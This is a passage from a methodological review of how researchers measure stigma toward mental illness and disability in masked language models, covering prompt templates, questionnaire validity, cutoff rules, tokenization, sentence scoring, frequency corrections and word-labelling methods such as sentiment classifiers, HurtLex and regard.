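Mina and colleagues looked for stigma against mental illness itself. They specified the person in each prompt, using common names and phrases like "a man", and left the illness blank. They then compared the scores that a model gave to mental and physical illnesses, based on logarithms of its probabilities. For English they tested MentalRoBERTa, and for Spanish a version of RoBERTa trained on biomedical and clinical texts. For the Spanish prompts, they started from a translation of the AQ-27 that psychologists had already validated on people.

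Both models gave mental illnesses significantly higher scores overall. The individual dimensions differed, as the table shows. Alpha measures how well the three prompts in a dimension agree.

| Dimension | Higher score, Spanish model | Alpha | Higher score, MentalRoBERTa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Physical | 0.97 | Mental | 0.99 |
| Dangerousness | Physical | 0.69 | Mental | 0.98 |
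| Fear | No significant difference | 0.77 | Mental | 0.97 |
| Coercion | Mental | 0.96 | Mental | 0.97 |
| Segregation | Mental | 0.92 | Mental | 0.98 |
| Avoidance | Mental | 0.80 | No significant difference | 0.80 |
| Help | Physical | 0.91 | Mental | 0.99 |
| Pity | Physical | 0.99 | Mental | 0.80 |
| Blame | Mental | 0.64 | Mental | 0.67 |

Mina and colleagues conclude that both models encode stigmatizing attitudes. The trouble with this conclusion is that some illnesses are simply mentioned more often than others. Let $m$ be a mental illness, $p$ a physical one and $s$ the rest of the sentence. By Bayes' rule,

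$$\log\frac{P(m \mid s)}{P(p \mid s)} = \log\frac{P(s \mid m)}{P(s \mid p)} + \log\frac{P(m)}{P(p)}$$

A masked model need not follow this rule exactly, but the rule is a reasonable guide. The first term on the right, which is the one of interest, measures how much better the statement suits the mental illness. The second measures how much more common the mental illness is in general. It is the same for every statement, so it raises or lowers all nine dimensions together.

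MentalRoBERTa's results look much like this. Its training text came largely from forums with names like "depression" and "Anxiety". It gave mental illnesses higher scores for help and pity as well as for anger and fear. If stigma alone explained these scores, we would expect the sentence about willingness to help to favour physical illnesses. Subtracting each illness's score in a neutral sentence, such as "A woman has ____", would remove most of the problem.

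The Spanish model is better evidence, because a difference in frequency can't explain why mental illness scored higher for coercion and blame but lower for help and pity. But the content of the questions may account for some of the pattern. In Lin and colleagues' English version, one of the three segregation prompts mentions a psychiatric hospital and another an asylum. "Schizophrenia" fits those sentences better than "diabetes" because psychiatric hospitals treat schizophrenia. The avoidance prompts describe contact, so a higher score for mental illness means less avoidance, unless Mina and colleagues reversed the scores. Anger and dangerousness, two of the most obviously hostile dimensions, scored higher for physical illness.

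The two studies also differ in what they count as mental illness. Mina and colleagues included Alzheimer's disease and dementia, reasoning that people often group them together, while Lin and colleagues used Alzheimer's as one of their physical controls.

To find out where the associations came from, Mina and colleagues scored sentences from related Reddit posts and from the Spanish model's training data for warmth and competence, two qualities that psychologists use to describe stereotypes. In both collections, sentences about physical illness tended to score higher for warmth. But their method couldn't separate opinions about an illness from opinions about people who have it. For example, people with depression often write "Depression is horrible" without expressing prejudice.

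### Agreement between the prompts

Mina and colleagues acknowledge that the AQ-27 "has not been validated for MLMs", meaning masked language models. Their defence is that prompts for the same dimension gave consistent results, and they measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists routinely use on questionnaires. For $k$ questions,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

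where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to question $i$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the summed score. Suppose three questions each have a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 3, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall in perfect step, the total has a variance of 9, and alpha is $1.5 \times (1 - 3/9) = 1$. Mina and colleagues' values ran from 0.64 to 0.99, and most were above 0.9. They consider even the lowest acceptable.

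In a survey, the variation comes from differences between people, so a high alpha means that someone who gives a hostile answer to one question tends to give hostile answers to the others. A single model has no population of respondents, so the variation here presumably comes from the different illnesses and names that Mina and colleagues put into the prompts. If "depression" is more common in the training text than "schizophrenia", it will tend to score higher in all three anger prompts, and alpha will be high whether or not the model associates either illness with anger.

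One could check this by computing alpha for a mix of prompts from different dimensions, such as one each from anger, help and pity. If alpha stayed near 0.9, the agreement between prompts would have little to do with the dimensions. Mina and colleagues report no alpha for such a mixture or for all 27 prompts together.

### Changing the wording

Mei and colleagues based their decision to use four templates on *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), in which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested whether models give the same answer when a factual prompt is reworded. They wrote 328 patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, and compared the top answers for every pair of patterns about the same fact. The best model, the larger BERT, gave matching answers 61.1% of the time. The two RoBERTa models that Mei and colleagues later used did so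 52.1% and 56.3% of the time.

In one example, BERT correctly gave Amsterdam as the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, when the prompt used the words "was born in". It gave Madagascar when the wording was "is native to", and Luxembourg with a third wording. Elazar and colleagues had even made the task easier by restricting the models to a list of suitable answers.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for the stigma test. Elazar and colleagues looked only at the top answer, so a change from "hard" to "difficult" would count as an inconsistency, even though it would hardly affect the share of negative words.

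Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) address the question more directly in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* by rewording bias tests. One was the pronoun test by Kurita and colleagues, which corrects for how often a model predicts male and female words in general. With the original template, in which a person "is" something, 21% of negative traits leaned towards men in RoBERTa-base. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 71%, reversing the apparent direction of the bias, while changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 3%. The figure for positive traits changed similarly, from 22% with "is" to 67% with "was" and 6% with "can be described as".

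They found smaller changes in a sentiment classifier. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 changed the conclusion about gender bias. Nine of these turned a significant difference into an insignificant one, three did the reverse, and one switched the direction of the bias. Similar problems affect models that write text. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found that the choice of prompts and metric could lead to conflicting conclusions about the same model. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (2024) calls for testing models with varied prompts.

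Comparing two conditions in the same template does not always cancel out the effect of wording. Seshadri and colleagues' pronoun test made this kind of comparison, and its result still changed with the wording. However, the test counted how many traits fell on either side of zero, and a small shift can move many traits across zero at once. Mei and colleagues report an average difference in probability, which should be more stable.

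Averaging over several templates also helps, though by less than it may seem. If each template adds its own error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two templates have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average over four is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4}(1 + 3\rho)$$

Averaging the four templates cuts the variance to a quarter if their errors are unrelated, but only to 85% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, an invented but plausible figure. Mei and colleagues' templates probably have strongly correlated errors, because each is the previous one with a few words removed. All four contain "it is ____", and none changes the tense, which had a large effect in the pronoun test. The variety of situations probably does more than the variety of templates to make their result reliable, since prompts about hiring a babysitter and meeting a neighbour have few words in common.

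The gap appears in all six models, which makes an accident of wording less likely. But Mei and colleagues give the size of the gap as one number per model, which doesn't show how much it varies between templates. Another study should include wordings that differ more, such as "I would feel ____ about renting" and "Renting a room to someone who has depression was ____".

### Validity for a person and for a model

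A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 90 prompt-based bias tests from 77 papers. In 11% they could not tell which bias the test was about, and in 22% they could not tell how an unbiased model should behave. Many other tests measured something different from what the researchers said they were measuring.

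For example, another team tested for ethnic bias with the prompt "People who came from ____ are pirates". If a model rates "Somalia" as more likely than "Austria", the difference may reflect prejudice or the fact that Austria has no coast.

Mei and colleagues do better than many on these criteria. They define stigma and say that an unbiased model would show no difference between stigmatized and control conditions. That standard is debatable in some cases, such as when a sex offender wants to babysit, but at least it is explicit.

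The questionnaire's record with people supports its use less strongly than it appears to. People answered the seven questions consistently, with an alpha of 0.92 in Link and colleagues' Ohio sample and, according to *Out of the silos*, 0.84 for the experts and 0.83 for the members of the public who rated conditions for Pachankis and colleagues. But in the 2014 leprosy study, the researchers wrote that they knew of no thorough analysis of the revised scale's measurement properties.

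Any validity the scale has also depends on the respondents, who know what it would be like to share a house and answer for themselves. A model estimates which word a writer would use in such a sentence, and the "I" could be a landlord, a character in a novel or someone complaining on Reddit. Mei and colleagues say that psychology questionnaires may not be enough to demonstrate explicit harm. It is safer to treat the results as a useful measure of how text associates conditions with judgements in certain situations than as the model's answers to a survey.

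Researchers could test validity for models directly by comparing a model's scores with the human ratings of the same 93 conditions. A strong correlation would suggest that the prompts capture the attitudes the scale was designed to measure. Mei and colleagues don't report this comparison or whether the seven situations give consistent results.

Reversed questions would be even more revealing. Psychologists include them in questionnaires to catch people who agree with everything, but all seven questions in the Social Distance Scale describe accepting someone. A researcher could add "It is ____ for me to refuse a room to someone who has depression". If the model associates depression with rejection, a word like "reasonable" should be more probable here than for a healthy tenant, and a word like "wrong" less probable. If the model merely predicts negative words near "depression", those words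 should be just as probable in the reversed sentence as in the original. BERT handled negation poorly in earlier experiments, so we can't assume that masked models would pass this test.

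## Collecting the predicted words

For each prompt, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a single blank has tens of thousands of candidates. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers keep only the most probable ones. They have used quite different rules for where to set the cutoff.

### Where to cut the list

Mei and colleagues keep the 50 most probable words for each prompt. These words always have a combined probability of at least 0.5, and the 50th word never has a probability above 0.0059. Mei and colleagues conclude that the models are very unlikely to predict any lower-ranked word. This is true of each discarded word individually, but together the discarded words may have up to half of the probability on some prompts. The score excludes them, whatever attitude they express.

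Keeping a fixed number of words also means that the lists end at very different probabilities. The least probable 50th word had a probability of 0.000003, about 2,000 times lower than the most probable 50th word. When a model is confident, the list includes words it would almost never use, but these do little harm because they add almost nothing to a sum of probabilities. The list leaves out plausible words when a model is unsure. Keeping words until their probabilities add up to a fixed total, such as 0.9, would treat all prompts alike but require more labelling. The extra work might be manageable because the same words recur often. Mei and colleagues' lists have roughly 900,000 entries across all models and prompts, but only 445 different words.

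Hutchinson and colleagues kept the model's ten most probable words for sentences such as "A deaf person is ____". A list this short would not show a change such as "dangerous" rising from 200th place to 12th when the sentence mentions mental illness. They also counted the negative words without weighting them by probability, so a negative word in first place with a probability of 0.3 counted the same as one in tenth place with a probability of 0.01.

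Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm (2021), in *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination*, also took ten words per sentence from BERT, but they put the blank after a verb, as in "The deaf person develops ____". Many of the predictions were punctuation marks or function words that didn't complete the sentence grammatically. The researchers removed these by hand, along with a few repeated or empty predictions. This left 83,268 of the 211,820 predictions, or about four for each of the 21,182 sentences. They write that the filter "sometimes" left fewer than ten words, but an average of four means that it did so for most sentences.

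They did not replace the lost words with others from further down the list, and they don't report how many words each group of sentences kept. If long descriptions of a person produced more punctuation than short ones, the results for some groups would be based on far fewer words than the results for others. Mei and colleagues' templates largely avoid this problem, because little except an adjective fits the blank in "It is ____ for me to".

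For their sentences about diagnosis and treatment, Lin and colleagues kept every predicted word with a probability above 0.01. This cutoff removes irrelevant words automatically. On Mei and colleagues' prompts, the cutoff would always give a shorter list than theirs, because the 50th word's probability never reached 0.01.

A threshold drops meanings that a model spreads over many words. Lin and colleagues, for example, counted common first names as gendered words. If a model gave 30 women's names a probability of 0.005 each, the threshold would drop them all, despite their total of 0.15, but keep a single pronoun at 0.02. For the stigma test, a top-50 list is probably the best of these rules, because many different words can express disapproval.

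### Words that do not fit the blank

A cut-off drops some of the words that the model ranked. The model also never ranks words that its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, splits into several tokens, because a blank holds only one.

Which words are split into pieces depends on the model's tokenizer. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, counted the split words in a set of short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". BERT's tokenizer split 19.6% of the words, including "souvenir", which became "so", "uven" and "ir". RoBERTa's split 40.3%. In two larger collections of English text, the figures were 8% for BERT and about 25% for RoBERTa.

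These percentages describe running text. Common judgements like "hard" and "easy" are almost certainly single tokens in every model, so the words lost are rarer ones. Many strong negative judgements in English are long words with a prefix, like "unconscionable" or "inadvisable", so the single-token limit may exclude more disapproving words than approving ones. That would make the measured gap smaller, though nobody seems to have checked.

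The limit has distorted at least one bias test. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) wanted to repeat an earlier experiment that compared European American and African American names, but only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. When they reran the original method with the reduced list, the result was no longer significant.

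Hassan and colleagues list the restriction to one-word predictions among their limitations and suggest letting the model predict several words. Lin and colleagues had already done this for the prompts they took from the Attribution Questionnaire. They start with a sentence like "I feel aggravated by a ____ with schizophrenia". If the model predicts a word that specifies no gender, such as "friend", they put a new blank in front of it, "a ____ friend with schizophrenia", which the model might fill with "female". They take the ten most probable words at each step and stop after three steps, because longer phrases have very low probabilities.

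The method works well for nouns, which readily take another word in front. It can't produce "out of the question" unless the model happens to start from "question". Applied to the stigma test, it would also show how fragile a one-word answer is. A model that puts "possible" in the blank seems to approve, but with a second blank in front it might add "not" or "barely". (Lin and colleagues chose blanks over free text because a limited set of answers is easier to analyse, and each added blank gives up some of that advantage.)

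### The six models

Mei and colleagues ran their prompts through six models that differ in size and training text.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 2019 | About 66 million | Books and Wikipedia, like BERT |
| RoBERTa-base | 2019 | 125 million | 160 GB of books, Wikipedia, news, stories and web pages |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | 355 million | Same as RoBERTa-base |
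| XLNet-large | 2019 | About 340 million | 158 GB of books, Wikipedia, news and web pages |
| BERTweet-base | 2020 | 135 million | 850 million tweets |
| BERTweet-large | 2020 or later | 355 million | 850 million tweets |

Mei and colleagues write that BERTweet-base was trained on 23 million tweets about COVID-19. According to *BERTweet* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2020), the base model was trained on 850 million tweets, nearly all from 2012 to 2019, and the 23 million were extra training data for two later variants. Mei and colleagues either described the model wrongly or used one of the variants. Which model they used could matter, because about a fifth of the stigmatized conditions are diseases, and people wrote about illness in unusual ways in 2020.

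The six models are also not six independent tests, because their training text overlaps. The two RoBERTa models share the same training text, and the table's figures suggest that the two BERTweet models do too. The training text of the four models other than BERTweet includes books and Wikipedia. A gap that appears in all six models is good evidence that the association is widespread in English text, including casual text, but weaker evidence that it would appear in a model trained on very different text.

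The models' tokenizers differ too. DistilBERT uses BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, BERTweet has one of 64,000, and RoBERTa and XLNet each have their own. A word can therefore be in one model's top 50 when another model can't predict it at all, which may explain some of the difference between their scores. Researchers could recompute the scores using only words that are single tokens in all six models. They wouldn't need to rerun the models, because Mei and colleagues published the predicted words with their code.

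XLNet fits the label "masked" only loosely, because Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) designed it to train without mask tokens. Training leaves the words of a sentence in place but predicts them in a random order. Each prediction may use only the words that come earlier in that order. For "New York is a city", the order might be "is", "a", "city", "New", "York". XLNet then predicts "New" from "is a city", and "York" from "is a city" together with "New". If both words were masked, BERT would predict each without using the other. Over many random orders, XLNet learns to predict a word from almost any mixture of the words before and after it.

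This is enough to fill a blank if the user gives the model the rest of the sentence and specifies which position to predict. Mei and colleagues don't explain how they did this. If they only typed in a mask symbol, as one does with the other five models, they gave XLNet a kind of input that was absent from its training, which may have made its predictions worse.

### Scoring whole sentences

Researchers can collect the model's top predictions for the blank, or they can write an answer themselves and measure the probability the model assigns to it.

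Masked models give the probability of a hidden token, not of a whole sentence, as *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) points out. The usual substitute for a sentence's probability is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) studied in detail. To compute it, one hides each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the true tokens.

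Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, adapted this to measure bias. They paid online workers in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence about mansions. The final set has 1,508 pairs. Let $M$ be the words that differ and $U$ the words that the two sentences share. The score of a sentence $S$ is

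$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \log P(u \mid U \setminus u,\; M)$$

where $U \setminus u$ means all the shared words except $u$. The words for the group stay visible throughout. If the model had to predict them, "John" would beat "Shaniqua" just because it is more common in the training text. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence wins, and an unbiased model should get 50%.

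RoBERTa-large scored 64.1% overall and 71.7% on disability, and BERT scored 60.5% and 61.7%. Only 60 pairs are about disability, so BERT's 61.7% is 37 pairs, which could fairly easily be chance.

For a study of stigma, the advantage is that nobody has to label predicted words and an answer can be any length, but the drawbacks seem greater. The test finds only the prejudices that someone thought to write down. The percentage counts small and large differences in score equally, although Nangia and colleagues examine the size of the differences separately. The sum also includes every shared word, such as "live" and "in" in the trailer park example. If these are easier to guess before "trailer parks" than before "mansions", the stereotyped sentence gets a higher score for reasons unrelated to alcohol.

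Synonyms also cause problems. Kauf and Ivanova warn that a word's score depends on how many alternatives it has, as with "computer" and "laptop". A researcher who tests only the word "hard" in "It is hard for me to rent a room" will underestimate the bias of a model that prefers "difficult". Adding up all the negative words in the model's top 50 predictions avoids this.

Kauf and Ivanova found that the original method gives inflated scores to words with several tokens. "Souvenir" may be a surprising word in a sentence, but each of its three tokens is easy to predict when the other two are visible. They recommend hiding the later tokens of a word along with the one being predicted. This inflation probably has a limited effect in CrowS-Pairs, because both sentences in a pair contain the same scored words. It could be a serious problem when researchers compare the names of illnesses, as Mina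 and colleagues did with scores of this type, because a long medical name might score well just for having many tokens.

### Correcting for how common a word is

Kurita and colleagues kept the blank but corrected for the fact that a model predicts some words almost anywhere. To test whether BERT associates programmers with men, they take the probability of "he" in "____ is a programmer". They then hide "programmer" as well and take the probability of "he" in "____ is a ____", which they call the prior. The association is the logarithm of the first divided by the second:

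$$\text{association} = \log \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

They do the same for "she" and subtract one result from the other. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) explains that an association is positive if the visible word made the answer more likely and negative if it made the answer less likely.

The same correction could apply to the stigma test. The target sentence would be "It is ____ for me to rent a room to someone who has depression", and the prior sentence would have a second blank in place of "depression". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

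| Word | Probability with "depression" | Prior | Ratio | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| dangerous | 0.02 | 0.004 | 5 | 1.61 |
| fine | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

In the uncorrected list, "hard" comes first, but it is nearly as probable without the mention of depression. The correction moves "dangerous" up the list because mentioning depression makes it five times as likely. However, the corrected list doesn't show that the model would still predict "dangerous" only one time in fifty, so the correction is better for studying associations than for studying what a model is likely to write.

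Using this method, Kurita and colleagues found significant associations in all five of their comparisons, while a test based on BERT's internal representations of words found none. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a set of tests for European languages, still includes the method. But the correction is incomplete. In BERT, 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative traits leaned towards men. This seems to reflect a leftover preference for "he" in sentences with an adjective, rather than a positive or negative bias towards men. The sentence used to measure the prior did not capture that preference because its second blank could hold any kind of word.

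A corrected score does not prove prejudice. *Hurtful Words* (2020), which applies the method to clinical notes, warns that the score may only reflect who gets an illness.

Mei and colleagues did not use this correction, and for their main comparison they mostly didn't need it. Kurita and colleagues compare two different words, "he" and "she", which have different priors. The stigma test compares the same word under two conditions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and there the prior $p_0$ cancels:

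$$\log\frac{p(w \mid c_1)}{p_0(w)} - \log\frac{p(w \mid c_2)}{p_0(w)} = \log\frac{p(w \mid c_1)}{p(w \mid c_2)}$$

The prior cancels in the same way if one subtracts a baseline share of negative words from both conditions, except when comparing "has depression" with "is healthy". Hiding the condition there leaves two different sentences, "someone who has ____" and "someone who is ____", each with its own prior.

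The second blank would be more useful in a new baseline prompt. Mei and colleagues made theirs by removing the whole description of the person. Replacing only the condition with a blank would keep the rest of the sentence and help separate the effect of depression from the effect of mentioning any condition.

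## Labelling the words by hand and by machine

After collecting the predicted words, researchers have to decide which ones express disapproval. Mei and colleagues labelled the words by hand. Others have used sentiment classifiers, lists of offensive words or, more recently, large language models. These methods measure different things, so "negative" can have quite different meanings in different studies.

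### The four labels

Mei and colleagues sorted their 445 words with four labels:

- Positive: the word indicates approval of the event in the prompt, or a positive attitude towards it.
- Negative: the word implies disapproval or a negative attitude.
- Neutral: the word implies neither.
- Irrelevant: the word makes the sentence illogical.

The labels describe the event, such as renting out a room, rather than the person. "Fine" and "terrible" are easy to label this way, but the right label for many other words depends on the situation. The table applies the definitions to five words in two prompts that begin "It is ____ for me to". Its labels are illustrations, not the study's own.

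| Word | … rent a room in my home to someone who has a criminal record | … have someone who has a criminal record as a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| safe | Positive | Positive |
| illegal | Negative, though it may only report a rule | Irrelevant, since having a neighbour breaks no law |
| hard | Negative, though it may only report an obstacle | Negative, since it suggests that living nearby is a strain |
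| unlikely | Negative, if it means "I don't want to" | Neutral, since people rarely choose their neighbours |
| important | Positive, since it sounds like a duty | Positive or irrelevant, depending on whether the annotator can think of a reason |

The paper doesn't make clear whether each word got one label or a separate label for each situation. Mei and colleagues write that researchers labelled each word "based on the prompt context", which suggests separate labels. But they also count unique words and refer to annotations "for each word", which suggests one label throughout. Anyone who reuses the labels should therefore check the annotation files published with the code.

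The paper also leaves out how many researchers did the labelling and how they settled disagreements. It gives only a measure of their agreement, a kappa of 0.83, which Mei and colleagues consider strong.

Whether the annotators could see the condition is also unreported, and may matter more. They might read "unusual" as a warning in a sentence about a sex offender and as a harmless remark in one about a wealthy tenant. If they labelled the word differently in the two sentences, their labels would add to the gap between the conditions. Giving each word a single label prevents this, but ignores real differences between renting a room and having a neighbour.

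A better design would have annotators label each word once per situation, without knowing the condition. With 445 words and seven situations, each annotator would make at most 3,115 decisions, and fewer in practice because not every word appears in every situation.

Labelling a word neutral rather than irrelevant can change the result, because Mei and colleagues discard irrelevant words before calculating the negative share. Suppose that negative words have a total probability of 0.3, positive words 0.2 and "important" 0.1. If the annotators label "important" neutral, the negative share is 0.3 out of 0.6, or 50%. If they label it irrelevant, the share is 0.3 out of 0.5, or 60%, although the model's predictions are the same.

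### What a negative label refers to

"It is hard for me to rent a room to someone who is homeless" could come from a landlord who dislikes homeless people, or from one who would like to help but has to ask for a deposit and a previous address. The definitions make "hard" negative in both cases.

Comparing with a control doesn't remove this ambiguity. A homeowner, one of the study's controls, has an address and probably a deposit, so renting to one is easier. Part of the gap may therefore reflect practical obstacles. These obstacles can themselves come from stigma, as when a landlord finds it hard to rent to someone because the neighbours would object, but we can't tell from the word alone which kind of difficulty the model has picked up.

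The same ambiguity exists in the text that models learn from. Hutchinson and colleagues searched 4,889 online comments that mentioned mental illness for words that were unusually common compared with other comments. "Homeless", "guns" and "drugs" had some of the strongest associations. A commenter who demands more shelters for people with schizophrenia adds to the link with "homeless" just as much as one who complains about them. But hostility was also common. Annotators had marked 21% of the comments about mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of the whole dataset.

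When Mina and colleagues tried to trace stigma to training text, they could not distinguish attitudes towards an illness from attitudes towards people who have it. For example, one sentence in their Spanish medical corpus describes a 74-year-old woman who was very anxious after an animal bite. It contains words for fear and suffering but no opinion of anxious people. They accept that some of what they counted as stereotypes of danger may come from sentences like this.

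Mei and colleagues' prompts are better in this respect because each is about dealing with a person rather than about the illness, so none can produce "It is sad to have depression". But a word like "hard" can still refer to the illness, as when the speaker finds it hard to watch a neighbour suffer.

Positive labels can be misleading too. In "It is brave to have someone who has schizophrenia as a neighbour", the word "brave" would presumably count as positive because it expresses approval, yet it implies that the neighbour is dangerous. "Generous" has a similar effect in the rental prompt. Words like these lower the measured stigma and words for practical obstacles raise it, but nobody has worked out which effect is bigger.

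One remedy would be to split the negative label into words for difficulty, such as "hard" and "impossible", and words for rejection, such as "wrong" and "disgusting". Researchers could make this split with the published predictions. A gap that persisted with only the rejection words would be much better evidence of hostility.

### Scoring words with a sentiment classifier

Hutchinson and colleagues labelled the words with a commercial sentiment model from Google, which scores a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). They gave BERT prompts such as "A deaf person is ____", and made more prompts by replacing "a person" with "my sibling", "my parent" or "my friend".

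Each predicted word was scored in the sentence "A person is ____" because the sentiment model itself reacts to mentions of disability. For most of the phrases that named a disability, a larger share of BERT's words scored as negative.

The carrier sentence leaves out the condition named in the prompt, but it can still contain a condition that BERT predicts. If BERT completes "A deaf person is ____" with "blind" or "disabled", the sentiment model scores "A person is blind" or "A person is disabled", and its own bias against disability again affects the score. A human annotator could recognize such a word as a description.

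This carrier would also be unsuitable for the stigma test, whose words describe an event. "A person is hard" means that someone is tough or cold, and "A person is illegal" is a slur against immigrants. The baseline prompt, as in "It is hard for me to rent a room to someone", would be a better carrier because it keeps the situation and leaves out the condition.

Hassan and colleagues used a similar method. Their prompts used 14 verbs, as in "The deaf person develops ____", and they kept the verb in the carrier sentence, "The person develops ____". They scored the results with the same Google service. Some prompts combined a disability with a race, a gender identity or sexual orientation, or both.

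| What the prompt mentions | Prompts | Mean sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None of these (control) | 14 | −0.013 |
| Disability | 168 | −0.088 |
| Disability and race | 1,008 | −0.080 |
| Disability and gender or sexuality | 2,856 | −0.088 |
| All three | 17,136 | −0.030 |

The difference between the disability prompts and the controls was statistically significant but only 0.075 on a scale two units long. Hassan and colleagues describe a score of −0.088 as between weakly negative and neutral. The scores in the disability group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the control group had only one sentence for each verb.

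The true difference may be slightly larger than the one in the table. The 12 disability phrases include "without a disability", so 14 of the 168 disability prompts are about people who don't have a disability. If those 14 scored the same as the controls, the other 154 would average about −0.095.

The last row is harder to explain. Prompts that mentioned all three attributes scored much closer to neutral and did not differ significantly from the controls. Hassan and colleagues suggest that the large number of sentences may be responsible, but a larger sample shouldn't by itself move an average towards zero. Perhaps a phrase like "the Hispanic intersex person in a wheelchair" is so rare in text that BERT defaults to ordinary words.

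The verb also affected the results. In the control sentences, which mentioned no disability, "has" led to negative words and "develops" to positive ones.

It is also doubtful how much of this is disapproval. Hassan and colleagues' list of words from the combined prompts includes "pain", "fear", "died" and "guilty". "The person feels pain" is an unpleasant sentence, but it doesn't express disapproval of anyone. A sentiment classifier measures how pleasant a text sounds, and text about disability can sound unpleasant because it mentions suffering. So the result shows that BERT predicted more unpleasant words for disabled people, which is a weaker finding than showing prejudice against them.

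### Counting hurtful words

An even simpler method is to look the words up in a list. In 2021, Debora Nozza and colleagues introduced HONEST, a test that counts how many of a model's completions are in HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive and hateful words. As *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) explains, each language version combines 28 words for people, half male and half female, with 15 templates such as "The [person] is known for ____", giving 420 prompts.

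If $T$ is the set of prompts and the model gives its $K$ most likely completions $c$ for each prompt $t$, the score is

$$\text{HONEST} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} \sum_{c \in \text{compl}(t, K)} \mathbb{1}_{\text{HurtLex}}(c)}{|T| \cdot K}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{HurtLex}}(c)$ is 1 if the completion $c$ contains a word from the lexicon and 0 if it doesn't. With 20 completions for each of 420 prompts, there are 8,400 in total. If 252 of them are hurtful, the score is 0.03, or 3%.

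The formula gives every completion the same weight regardless of rank, so the score depends on how many completions are counted. Touileb and Nozza (2022) found in *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* that a Danish version of BERT scored 5.0% on its top completion alone but 3.4% on its top 20.

The denominator also includes meaningless completions. Two of the nine models that Touileb and Nozza tested, one Swedish and one Danish, scored exactly zero on their top completions, but both mostly returned punctuation marks and other meaningless text, so their scores don't show that they are free of bias. Mei and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling such completions "irrelevant" and removing them from the calculation.

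Touileb and Nozza also scored the completed sentences with Perspective, a toxicity classifier, because a lexicon can miss subtle insults. The two methods gave different results for NorBERT, a Norwegian model. When they averaged over 12 of the lexicon's categories, hurtful words were about equally common for women and men. According to Perspective, 2.8% of sentences were toxic and about women, and 1.2% were toxic and about men. Sentences about women were more toxic in all nine models.

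The classifier may have found insults that the lexicon lacks. But it rated whole sentences, including the word for the person, so the word "woman" itself may also have affected the ratings. A carrier sentence like Hutchinson and colleagues' would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

Perspective didn't support Danish or Norwegian, so Touileb and Nozza first translated the sentences into English. They checked the translation step on a Swedish model, since Perspective supported Swedish, and 96.8% of the sentences got the same rating before and after translation. Most of the rest had been translated correctly. For example, Perspective rated "the women worked as slaves" as toxic in English but not in Swedish. Perspective's standard for toxicity may therefore differ between languages.

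The problem is more serious with lexicons. Elsafoury and Hartmann extended HONEST to more groups and ran it on models that write text. Bloom, one of the multilingual models, scored 27% in English, 11.2% in Modern Standard Arabic and 1.4% in German. They found that the Arabic and German lexicons lacked hurtful words specific to those languages and even included some English ones, so the low German score doesn't show that Bloom is far less offensive in German.

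The English lexicon has 3,360 entries, the German one 2,043 and the Arabic one 1,147. Lexicon size can't fully explain the lower scores in German and Arabic, because Bloom scored higher in Arabic than in German. Elsafoury and Hartmann found that completions in both languages were more often unrelated to the prompt, which would also lower the scores. Touileb and Nozza noticed ambiguous and wrong entries in the Norwegian lexicon, which was machine-translated from Italian.

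Even a perfect list of insults would miss most of the bias the stigma test is meant to measure. The words "hard", "impossible" and "unwise" can all express rejection of a tenant, but none is offensive. Elsafoury and Hartmann likewise found many completions with implicit stereotypes that the lexicon couldn't detect.

The formula would work with another list, though. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) describes a software package in which users supply their own list of hurtful words. That list could be the words that Mei and colleagues labelled negative. The result would be close to Mei and colleagues' own measure, except that it would ignore how probable each word is and leave the irrelevant words in the total.

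### Regard

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Emily Sheng and colleagues proposed a different kind of label, called regard, which describes how a text presents a group, whatever its tone. "The man with schizophrenia was delighted that the police had let him go" sounds cheerful but presents him as a suspect. The surgeon in "The deaf surgeon wept for the patients she had lost" comes across as skilled and caring, although the sentence is sad. Sentiment labelling would probably rate the first sentence positive and the second negative, which is the reverse of what a study of prejudice needs.

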